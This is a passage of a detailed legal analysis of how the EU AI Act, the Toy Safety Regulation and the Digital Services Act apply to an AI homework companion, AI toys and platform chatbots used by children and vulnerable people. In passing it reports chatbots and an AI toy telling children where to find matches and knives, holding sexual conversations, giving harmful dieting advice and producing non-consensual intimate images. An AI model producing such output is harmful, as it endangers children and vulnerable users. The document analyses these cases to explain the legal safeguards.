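The companion is not high-risk as long as it only explains schoolwork, whether parents buy it for use at home or a school buys it for a class. The European Commission excludes tutoring systems that give pupils feedback from the high-risk category, because they support learning and generally do not decide a pupil's educational path. It also excludes software that pupils choose to use themselves, unless it leads to a recognised qualification.

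The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* describes a learning companion for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD that adjusts its pace and offers stress-reducing exercises. This companion is not high-risk either, provided it is not meant for grading or assessing pupils. For education, the Annex III test is how far a system can affect someone's schooling, and a companion's terrible answer to an unhappy child may not affect her schooling at all.

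Now suppose schools ask for marks, and the company adds a feature that grades tests on fractions. If the marks count towards a pupil's final grade, the system is high-risk even if a teacher approves each mark, because in the Commission's view human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose. A report at the end of each unit, with a grade and a list of strengths and weaknesses, also makes the system high-risk if teachers are meant to use it to decide final marks. A tool that only averages marks teachers have already given can avoid the high-risk classification because it performs a narrow procedural task, as long as it does not profile pupils.

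A company could also limit the effect of adding grades by selling the grading tool separately. The Commission treats several components as one system if together they influence a decision about a person, but it leaves out functions that are genuinely separable and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. If the chat and the grading tool were independent products, the high-risk duties would apply to the tool that marks the fractions but not to the chat in which the 12-year-old writes that she is stupid.

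### How Article 25 shifts duties along the chain

When one company builds on another's system, Article 25 determines which of them is the provider of the high-risk version. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the amended text.

Under paragraph 1, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The last rule expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, which are built on a general model and can serve many purposes.

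For example, the homework company might take a developer's ready-made assistant, which the developer did not offer for any high-risk use, and sell it to schools as a grading tool. The company would then become the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the assistant's purpose. A school that bought the chat-only companion and set it up to mark end-of-term tests would probably also become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that few schools could meet.

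Paragraph 2 then releases the first provider from a provider's duties for that specific system, but requires it to help the new one. The first provider must cooperate closely, hand over necessary information and give reasonable technical access. These duties were already in the original Act. The 2026 amendment added that the help must include, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
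- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the cooperation duties among the main compromises that negotiators reached in May. None of the 47 recitals in the EU's amending regulation explains why legislators chose these three items.

The duty to disclose failures is the most promising addition for users whom nobody has assessed. If a developer knows that its assistant gets worse in long conversations or makes more mistakes in Polish, it must disclose this where it matters for compliance. But, as with Article 53, the duty covers only what the developer already knows, and Article 25 does not require it to look for failures that occur when children use the assistant. Technical access partly makes up for this, because the new provider can use it to run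 its own tests.

It is less clear whether paragraph 2 helps a company that uses a model through an API. The paragraph applies to whoever first placed an "AI system" on the market, and a model alone is not a system. If the homework company wrote the interface, instructions and filters itself, it was the provider of the companion from the start, and there is no earlier provider to help it. But a developer's API may include baseline rules and filters as well as the model, so a court might treat the API as a system. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the question.

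Paragraph 4 helps the company more. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of its components to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of what a supplier might supply, so model developers are clearly included. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general models.

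### Whether a usage policy releases the developer

Paragraph 2 exempts the first provider from the duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Act does not prescribe where this must be stated, but a usage policy seems a natural place, and a sentence forbidding every use listed in Annex III would probably be enough.

A ban on products for children, like the one in Google's terms for the Gemini API, is a weak basis for the exception on its own. The exception is about high-risk systems, and the same terms would allow a tool that grades adults at an evening college, which is as high-risk as one that grades 12-year-olds. Google could still argue that its ban excluded the tool for 12-year-olds. OpenAI and Anthropic allow products for minors, so they would need to exclude high-risk uses in some other way.

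A ban in the terms of service may also fail if the developer's advertising contradicts it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose would then include those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not prevent this if the provider's examples or marketing promote such uses. The Commission wrote this about classification, not the exception in paragraph 2, but a court would probably be just as sceptical of a developer that banned grading in its policy and advertised its system to schools for that use.

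Developers therefore have two reasons to write a clear ban. It can keep their own system out of the high-risk category, and it can free them from having to help customers who turn the system into a high-risk one. This exception does not depend on whether the developer enforces its ban. A developer that prohibits grading but never checks what its customers build could have no duty to help them under paragraph 2, while a competitor that allows grading would have to disclose its system's known failures.

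Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that paragraph 4 has no such exception. As the Act is worded, a usage policy that releases the developer from paragraph 2 does not release it from the written agreement. This may not help the homework company much in practice, because a developer whose policy forbids grading can refuse to make an agreement about a grading tool and cut off the company's access for breaking the policy. The company would then have to find another model, which is better than selling a high-risk system without the information it needs.

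### What disappears when the companion only chats

The duties in Article 25 apply only when someone provides a high-risk system. If the companion only explains schoolwork, the company cannot use either paragraph to get information from the developer.

| Duty under the AI Act | Companion that only chats | Companion that grades |
|---|---|---|
| Developer gives integrators general documentation (Article 53) | Yes, with an exemption for some open models | Yes, with the same exemption |
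| Developer assesses systemic risk (Article 55) | Only for the most capable models | Only for the most capable models |
| First provider discloses known failures and gives access for tests (Article 25(2)) | No | Yes, if the company repurposed an existing system and no exception applies |
| Developer and company agree in writing on information and help (Article 25(4)) | No | Yes |
| Company runs a risk management system for the product (Article 9) | No | Yes |
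| Company monitors the product after sale and reports serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | No | Yes |

According to Schnurr, the provider of a high-risk system must also document how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Developers' published tests usually lack a similar measure, a separate failure rate for each group. A company that grades pupils would have to document accuracy for its 11- to 14-year-olds, and could use paragraph 4 to ask the developer for help. The figures would mainly measure how well the tool grades, though the risk management system would also have to consider risks to pupils' health and safety.

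The company that offers only the chat can still ask the developer for the same information, but the developer can refuse. The company's DPIA does not secure this information either, because a processor's duty to help under data protection law concerns its handling of personal data and may not extend to its safety test results. The company still has one duty towards the authorities. As Schnurr notes, EU market surveillance law covers AI systems of every risk class, and a provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But a company that has never tested its product on distressed pupils may have no reason to believe that such a risk exists.

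### How much suppliers should disclose

Paragraph 4 does not list the information that a supplier must provide, and people disagree about how far the duty should extend. The main argument for broad disclosure is that integrators need it. Schnurr cites several authors who concluded that, in complex supply chains, the provider of a high-risk system cannot fully comply with the Act on its own. Companies in these chains often know little about anyone beyond their direct suppliers and customers. The legislators moved some way toward broad disclosure when they wrote known failures and access for testing into paragraph 2.

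Schnurr accepts that sharing information is vital but wants narrower limits. He would apply paragraph 4 only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. A supplier could rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless its conduct showed that it knew of and accepted such a use. It could also refuse any request not necessary for a specific legal duty. He worries that suppliers with many customers would otherwise receive too many speculative requests, and that some would stop serving areas such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

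His paper is part of a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft provided support or input for the series, though the centre says they are not responsible for the contents. Large suppliers would still benefit from the limits he proposes.

Trade secrets are another point of conflict. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could tell providers which risks they have found, what they tested, how performance varies between contexts and what makes it worse. This information would be very useful to the homework company, but he describes performance figures as commercially sensitive and information about weaknesses as useful to attackers. He therefore proposes publishing the harmless parts, sharing others under confidentiality agreements, and showing the most sensitive only to a regulator or a trusted third party. A company that received only a third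 party's assurance would know that someone had looked at the tests, but might not learn how the model responds to 12-year-olds.

Schnurr also sensibly suggests that how much a provider may ask for should depend on how strongly the component affects the risks of the finished system. In the homework companion, the model writes every answer, so the company could justify asking for a great deal.

Schnurr's case for letting suppliers opt out depends on the kind of supplier. An AI agent that sorts job applications may consult a search engine while it runs, and the search engine's owner may never find out, so it would be unreasonable to expect a written agreement from that owner. The developer of a general model, by contrast, can ask its API customers what they are building, though most developers did not ask PIRG. Under Schnurr's proposal, a developer would remain bound if it knowingly accepted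 a high-risk use, but probably not if it banned the use and never asked.

If the homework company reaches the model through a cloud host such as Amazon's Bedrock, it may have a contract with the host but none with the developer. Schnurr proposes that the host get the information from the developer and pass it on, but he acknowledges that paragraph 4 hardly covers the developer's duties to the host. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which could cover such cases.

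### What applies now and what applies later

The rules that would help the grading company most do not apply yet. The amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed them mainly because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

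According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if the provider substantially modifies them after that date. A company could therefore keep a grading tool outside the rules for years by putting it on sale in November 2027. However, systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending regulation refers to a significant change in a system's design but does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as one, even though that could well be the change that affects pupils most.

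Model developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

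Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The AI Office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general models. The homework company can now use it to report a developer that fails to supply the documentation required by Article 53, even though the company's companion is not high-risk.

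So far, the Commission's best-known questions have been about other dangers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the EU to build up its capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

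The AI Office's powers over finished products depend on who made them. Since the amendment, it alone supervises most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, as well as those integrated into the largest online platforms. It therefore supervises ChatGPT for Teens. The homework companion runs on another company's model, so a national authority supervises it. If that authority needs more information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to request it from the developer.

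## What the EU AI Act says about vulnerable people

If the homework companion only explains schoolwork, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it. Some of the Act's rules on vulnerable people still apply, because they cover AI systems of every risk class.

| Provision | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025 |
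| Duty to reveal that a user is talking to an AI, Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to consider under-18s and other vulnerable groups, Article 9(9) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products such as toys |
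| Fundamental rights impact assessment, Article 27 | Some deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

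The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions. An authority has to establish all of them:

1. A company places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The exploitation is meant to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
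4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or another, or is reasonably likely to.

The company does not need to have intended any of this. Article 5(1)(a), which bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, also requires that the system appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) has no such requirement, because children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make such decisions.

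The second condition excludes a lot of bad treatment, because a system exploits a vulnerability only if it makes use of it in a harmful way. In the European Commission's view, an app that people with disabilities cannot operate is inaccessible, not exploitative. A system that works badly for poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them either. That changes if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing to correct it. A company that has never measured how its product treats such people is therefore harder to accuse than one that has measured it and ignored the result.

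The list of protected groups also has gaps. Age covers everyone under 18 as well as older people, and disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. The social and economic category includes people in extreme poverty, ethnic and religious minorities, and sometimes people who are temporarily unemployed or in debt. Loneliness alone does not put someone in this category, since anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits an isolated 80-year-old man might break Article 5(1)(b) because of his age. If he were 40 and in good health, an authority would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and show that the app used manipulative or deceptive techniques.

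### How much harm is significant

The Act does not define significant harm, but the European Commission suggests considering how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Physical, psychological and financial harm can all count. A chatbot that encourages self-harm reaches the threshold, but bruises or brief discomfort are usually not enough. Harm that would be minor for an adult may still be significant for a child.

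The guidelines give conflicting advice about close cases. They recommend a precautionary approach when the harm to vulnerable people is uncertain, but also recommend reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which approach prevails.

It also matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Foreseeability is judged objectively, so a company that sells a chatbot to children cannot excuse itself by saying it never tested the chatbot on them. But it does not have to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in her life that it knows nothing about.

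### Toys, games and companions

Several examples in the European Commission's guidelines closely resemble products already on sale. One is an AI toy that offers children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing. A third is a system that imitates human emotions so convincingly that children become unhealthily attached to it. For people with disabilities, the guidelines describe a therapy chatbot that exploits its users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.

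A companion app is still allowed to keep its users more engaged by seeming human, provided it is unlikely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. A banned app could have the same voice, personality and even model as a permitted one. To find out which kind it is selling, a company would have to study what happens to its users over weeks or months, but system cards mostly report single conversations.

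FoloToy's bear Kumma is a harder case than the toy in the guidelines, which urges children to do dangerous things. Kumma told testers where to find matches and knives. An authority could argue that the bear made use of a child's curiosity, but a toymaker could plausibly reply that it only answered questions.

The guidelines are stricter about a well-being chatbot that gives dangerous advice, such as exercising heavily without rest or water. The chatbot breaks Article 5(1)(a) if some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions. This is so even though the provider meant to improve users' health. In the EU, the dieting advice that Tessa gave to people with eating disorders would raise a similar question.

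### What the Commission expects of a model's developer

Article 5 bans systems, not models, but a developer that sells only API access would have difficulty arguing that it has not placed any system on the market. The European Commission interprets API access as one way of supplying a system, and it applies the bans to general-purpose systems, including those meant for integration into other companies' products. An open-source licence does not exempt a system from the bans.

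Under the guidelines, each company should take the measures it is best placed to take. A developer should not release a general-purpose system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. It should build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as feasible and proportionate. It should also exclude prohibited uses in its terms and explain to customers what human oversight the system needs.

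The European Commission therefore expects most developers to do more than set a usage policy. It makes some allowance for bans that depend on a very specific use, such as inferring emotions in schools, because a developer may not know where its customers use that function. In those cases, the developer may have to rely mainly on its terms and instructions. It should still act if it learns that a customer is misusing the system. Sometimes it should also check for misuse, but it should not monitor everything its customers do.

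OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy after PIRG's report is roughly the reaction the guidelines call for once a developer knows of a problem. The guidelines also support expecting a developer that lets toymakers use its model to make sure beforehand that the model does not exploit children, since children are foreseeable users. Even a developer that forbids products for children would struggle to call such use unforeseeable after PIRG found so many toys advertised as running on its models. But this expectation covers only behaviour serious enough to break Article 5, so it does not oblige a developer to find out how often its model gives a 12-year-old a poor answer.

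### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The two newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Users of X had obtained such images from the chatbot Grok. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament added both bans to the original proposal in March 2026.

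A provider breaks these bans if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if the system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A deployer breaks the bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

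The recitals of the amending regulation list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must account for users who try to get round them. This is much more specific than anything in Article 5(1)(b), and it gives providers a strong reason to test before release.

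Testing whether an AI system will generate child sexual abuse material is legally risky, because producing the material is normally a crime. The Act's recitals allow such testing as part of checking compliance where national law provides a defence, so a small integrator should take legal advice before testing.

The bans do little about what a chatbot says to a child. The EU directive that defines child sexual abuse material covers mainly visual depictions and live performances. Sexual conversations like the ones PIRG reported from Kumma are therefore probably outside both bans, so an authority would have to rely on the four conditions of Article 5(1)(b).

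### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Under Article 50(1), the provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. One of the Act's recitals adds that if the system is also meant for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, providers should take their characteristics into account. A separate duty requires providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and the July 2026 amendment postponed it by four months for older systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the postponement does not cover the duty to inform users, which some providers have confused with the marking duty.

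The homework company, as the provider of the companion, has to design this notice. A sentence that an 11-year-old understands would probably be enough. A single notice would probably not be enough for a talking device used by people with dementia, because a user may have forgotten it by the evening. The Act requires the information no later than the first interaction. A provider that follows the recital would also repeat it, but the Act does not specify how often.

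A notice also prevents only some harm, because a child who knows she is talking to a machine can still follow its advice or become attached to it.

### Vulnerable groups in high-risk systems

If the homework company adds grading and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, Article 9 requires it to run a risk management system. Under Article 9(9), it must also consider whether the companion, given its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, where appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. The rule also matters for products that seem to be for adults. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applications may not have thought of minors, even though 16-year-olds apply for apprenticeships.

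Considering a group is less demanding than testing the system on it. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics defined in advance, but the Act sets no minimum number of tests for each group and no maximum failure rate. The company might write carefully about dyslexic pupils without ever testing the tool on their work. An authority could judge that inadequate, but it would have no fixed standard to cite.

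Article 27 also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. The assessment must identify the groups that the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, and describe the human oversight and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation must then notify the authority of the results.

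A state school that uses the grading companion would have to carry out this assessment. The school is well placed to write part of it because its teachers know which pupils have dyslexia and which arrived last month speaking little Polish, but it has few ways to find out how the tool marks those pupils' work. Since the July 2026 amendment, the school may reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the AI Office must produce a template questionnaire. This will save time, but if the data protection assessment did not cover dyslexic pupils, the reused parts will omit them too.

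Parents who buy the companion for use at home don't have to carry out such an assessment, because the Act exempts purely personal use from deployers' duties. A school that uses the version without grades doesn't have to carry one out either.

### When an AI toy is high-risk

If the homework company puts its companion into a plush owl for 8-year-olds, the companion could be high-risk even if Annex III doesn't cover it, because EU safety law already covers toys. An AI toy is high-risk if the AI is a safety component of the toy or is itself a product under toy law, and the toy also requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an independent body) because of risks to health or safety.

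A component can count as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure may endanger people. A chatbot meant to entertain does not meet the first condition. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 illustrate the second with AI that saves fuel in a household gas appliance. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. The draft counts incorrect outputs as failures and serious psychological trauma as harm to health.

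By the same reasoning, the owl's chatbot would be a safety component if a bad answer could realistically lead a child to play with matches. The company might object that an accurate answer about where people keep matches is not a failure. That defence seems weak for a toy, but no court has decided the point.

The condition about third-party assessment has caused more dispute. Toy law lets a manufacturer assess its own toy if it applies harmonised standards (technical standards recognised under EU law) that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, an independent body must assess the toy. Toymakers wanted to know whether a toy that qualifies for self-assessment could still be high-risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Manufacturers of toys using AI set to face strict AI Act regime* that the Commission had added a paragraph to the new toy law during negotiations that interpreted the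 condition broadly, and that industry considered this paragraph inconsistent with the AI Act. The following month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had dropped an earlier guidance document with a similar interpretation but had not ruled out using it again.

The broad reading largely prevailed. According to a recital in the final toy law, choosing self-assessment does not affect a toy's classification as high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, however, that classification does not by itself require manufacturers to use an independent body. They can still assess their own toys if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

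As with grading tools, a toymaker that has sold at least one unit of a toy before the duties start on 2 August 2028 may keep making that toy without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. National authorities will supervise AI toys, even if one company makes both the toy and the general AI model inside it.

### What the Toy Safety Regulation adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), known as the Toy Safety Regulation, replaces a 2009 directive. It covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14, even if they also have other functions. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but mostly applies from 1 August 2030, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Until then, toys must comply with the old directive. Toys lawfully placed on the market under that directive before August 2030 may stay on sale afterwards, according to Eduverse's *Toy Safety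 Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*.

Manufacturers must assess a toy's safety before selling it. The most relevant addition is that, for digitally connected toys, this assessment should include any risk to mental health, where appropriate. The owl's manufacturer would have to consider whether an 8-year-old might become dependent on the toy, which few plush toy manufacturers have had to do before.

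But the European Union deliberately left other hazards of AI in toys to the AI Act and set no specific safety requirements for them. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* concludes that the regulation itself adds less than it first appears to, because the rules on data protection and AI conduct are in other laws. If the owl is not high-risk, neither law sets detailed requirements for its answers. It is still subject to the general requirement that toys be safe, the assessment of mental health risks from 2030, and the AI Act's bans and notice requirement.

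An internet-connected toy that speaks or films may also need an independent cybersecurity check under another EU law. That check would make it harder for a stranger to take over the owl, but it would not cover what the owl tells a child. Nor would needing the check make the owl high-risk, because assessments required only for risks other than health and safety don't count under the amended AI Act.

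### What remains for the homework companion

The companion that only chats is software for schoolwork and probably not a toy. The company must currently tell pupils that they are talking to an AI and keep the companion from exploiting them. It must also take steps to support its staff's knowledge of AI, taking into account the people they will use the system on, though the Act does not require a particular level of knowledge.

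A company that offers an AI companion to pupils could break the law through features that look like ordinary marketing. Suppose it wants longer sessions, so it has the companion tell pupils that it will be sad if they log off and that they will lose their points. Some 12-year-olds stay up past midnight for weeks, sleep badly and become anxious. The company has used their age to change their behaviour, and the harm is serious and foreseeable, so all four conditions of Article 5(1)(b) are arguably met. If the model behaved this way without the company asking it to, the developer might also have to explain its safeguards.

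New functions can trigger other bans. If the company adds a drawing tool that accepts photographs, a pupil may try to use it to make a fake nude image of a classmate. The company would then need safeguards that reliably prevent this, even if its terms of use already forbid it. If the companion begins to accept speech and a school uses it to infer pupils' moods from their voices, the ban on emotion recognition in education applies, except for medical or safety reasons. A distress filter that reads only typed messages should fall outside that ban, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data such as a voice or a face.

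None of these provisions helps a pupil who types that she is stupid and gets a cheerful hint about fractions in reply. The companion has told her that it is an AI, and it has not exploited her age or distorted her behaviour. Nor do the provisions help if the company's distress alert reaches nobody until Monday. A single cruel answer might do real harm, but an authority would struggle to show exploitation. Article 5 also doesn't normally cover explanations that are worse in Polish than in English, or answers that confuse a dyslexic pupil. Adults face similar gaps. For example, a support line does not exploit a farmer by giving him wrong advice about pesticides in a poorly tested language.

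The company is allowed to look for some of these failures. Article 4a, added in July 2026, lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as information on pupils' disabilities or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias that is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. For systems that are not high-risk, the article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

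## What the Digital Services Act requires when a platform adds a chatbot

The AI Act does not require the homework company to find out how its chat-only companion treats unhappy pupils. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does require some companies to look for harm to children before offering them a chatbot. The DSA covers a chatbot only when it is part of certain kinds of service, which excludes most products built on a general model.

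### Which services the Act covers

The DSA regulates intermediaries, companies that carry, store or help people find information that others provide. The two kinds that matter most for chatbots are online platforms and online search engines. A platform stores information at a user's request and shares it with the public, as a social network does with posts. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. Once a platform or search engine has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, the Commission can designate it as very large, which subjects it to stricter duties.

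A developer that only sells API access is neither a platform nor a search engine, because it sends text to an integrator's software and publishes nothing. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the Commission indicated in October 2025 that large AI models could come under the Act if a company integrated them into a service it had already designated. The duties then fall on the company that runs the service. When Snap put My AI into Snapchat, for example, Snap ran the platform and OpenAI only supplied the model.

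This is reasonable because the platform decides where the chatbot appears, which users see it and whether they can turn it off. But the platform did not train the model, and the DSA, unlike the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, gives it no right to information from the developer. A platform that has to assess a chatbot's risks to 13-year-olds under the DSA must negotiate for the developer's results or run its own tests.

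### Article 28 and minors on online platforms

Article 28(1) requires online platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are exempt, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. Article 28(2) forbids platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

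The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) interpret Article 28(1). They do not bind the courts, but the Commission has committed to applying them when it judges a platform. A platform that follows all of them could still breach Article 28(1).

A platform is accessible to minors if its terms allow them, if minors are its target or its main users, or if the company is otherwise aware that some of its users are minors. Article 28 applies even if the platform's terms ban minors, unless the company also has effective measures to keep them out. The DSA is stricter here than the AI Act, under which an unenforced ban may release a developer from helping its customers.

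It is less clear how hard a platform must look for children. The EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, raised this problem in its 2025 comments on the draft guidelines. The draft listed situations in which a company "may be aware" of minors, which suggested that it had no duty to find out, but it also told companies to consider the number of users when assessing risks. The European Commission's final version lists situations in which a company "can reasonably be expected to be aware" of minors, such as when it promotes the platform to them or when independent research finds them there. But Article 28(3) does not oblige a platform to process extra personal data to determine whether a user is a minor. A platform can probably satisfy both the guidelines and Article 28(3) by surveying a sample of its users instead of checking everyone's age.

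When a platform sets an age limit, the European Commission considers asking users for their date of birth an inadequate way to enforce it, because such self-declaration is too easy to get round. The Commission expects platforms to verify ages if they restrict a service to adults because of risks to minors, and accepts well-audited age estimation for lower limits, such as 13.

### The risk review for a built-in chatbot

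Before choosing its measures, a platform should review the risks to minors. According to the European Commission, the review should cover how likely minors are to use the service, how the service might harm or benefit them, how likely and severe the harm is, and what the platform already does about it. The platform should rate the level of risk by clear criteria and choose metrics that will show over time whether its measures work. It should also ask children and their guardians for their views.

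Platforms should repeat the review at least once a year and whenever they make a significant change. The guidelines give two examples of such a change: integrating generative AI tools and expanding to new groups of users. A platform that adds a chatbot in March should therefore not wait for its next annual review in November.

This review resembles a data protection impact assessment, but the platform should also publish the outcome before the next review, leaving out sensitive security details. Parents could then see, for example, that a platform rates its chatbot as a medium risk to minors, and ask why.

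The guidelines also contain several recommendations specifically about AI chatbots:

- The platform should assess the risks to minors before it makes the chatbot available to them.
- The chatbot should not start automatically, and the platform should not encourage minors to use it.
- Minors and their guardians should be able to opt out, and it should be easy to turn the chatbot off.
- The platform should not display the chatbot prominently, suggest it as a contact or group it with the user's friends.
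- A warning in child-friendly language should remain accessible throughout the conversation and explain that the chatbot differs from a person and can be wrong.
- The chatbot must not steer minors toward purchases or commercial content.

These recommendations go well beyond the AI Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Several would also be awkward for a company that wants many people to use its new chatbot. For example, Snap shared some My AI messages with Microsoft so that ads could appear in the answers, a practice that would now be hard to defend for users under 18.

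Most of the European Commission's list is about how the platform presents the chatbot. For the chatbot's answers, the Commission asks only that it suit minors' evolving capacities and be designed "in a way that is safe for them". It sets no number of test conversations and does not specify what a chatbot should do when an unhappy child writes to it. A platform could base a respectable review on the developer's published scores, even though those scores come from a different product. The best argument against doing so is the recommendation on metrics, because a platform can hardly monitor whether its measures work without looking at how its own chatbot answers.

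Article 28 is also limited to minors. The Commission encourages platforms to use the same measures for everyone, but Article 28 does not require them to consider a user with dementia who cannot find the setting that turns the chatbot off.

National authorities supervise most platforms that are not very large, and they may act on few complaints. Germany's authority acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That figure covers complaints about every part of the DSA, and many may have been unfounded, so it is only weak evidence of how the authority would treat a complaint about a chatbot.

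### Articles 34, 35 and 42: the largest services

The strictest duties apply to the 28 platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. Article 34 requires each to assess the systemic risks in the EU that come from the design, functioning or use of its service and its "related systems". These risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

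The company must carry out this assessment at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as age verification or design changes, against the risks it has found. Article 42 covers the reports the company must send to the authorities and publish. Independent auditors check the company's compliance every year, and the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

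Article 34 covers more of the people developers rarely test for than Article 28 does. Mental well-being matters at any age, so the assessment should consider adults in crisis and lonely older people as well as teenagers. The article also requires companies to consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. If a very large platform's chatbot handled distress well in English but badly in Polish, the platform would have difficulty justifying an assessment that left out Polish.

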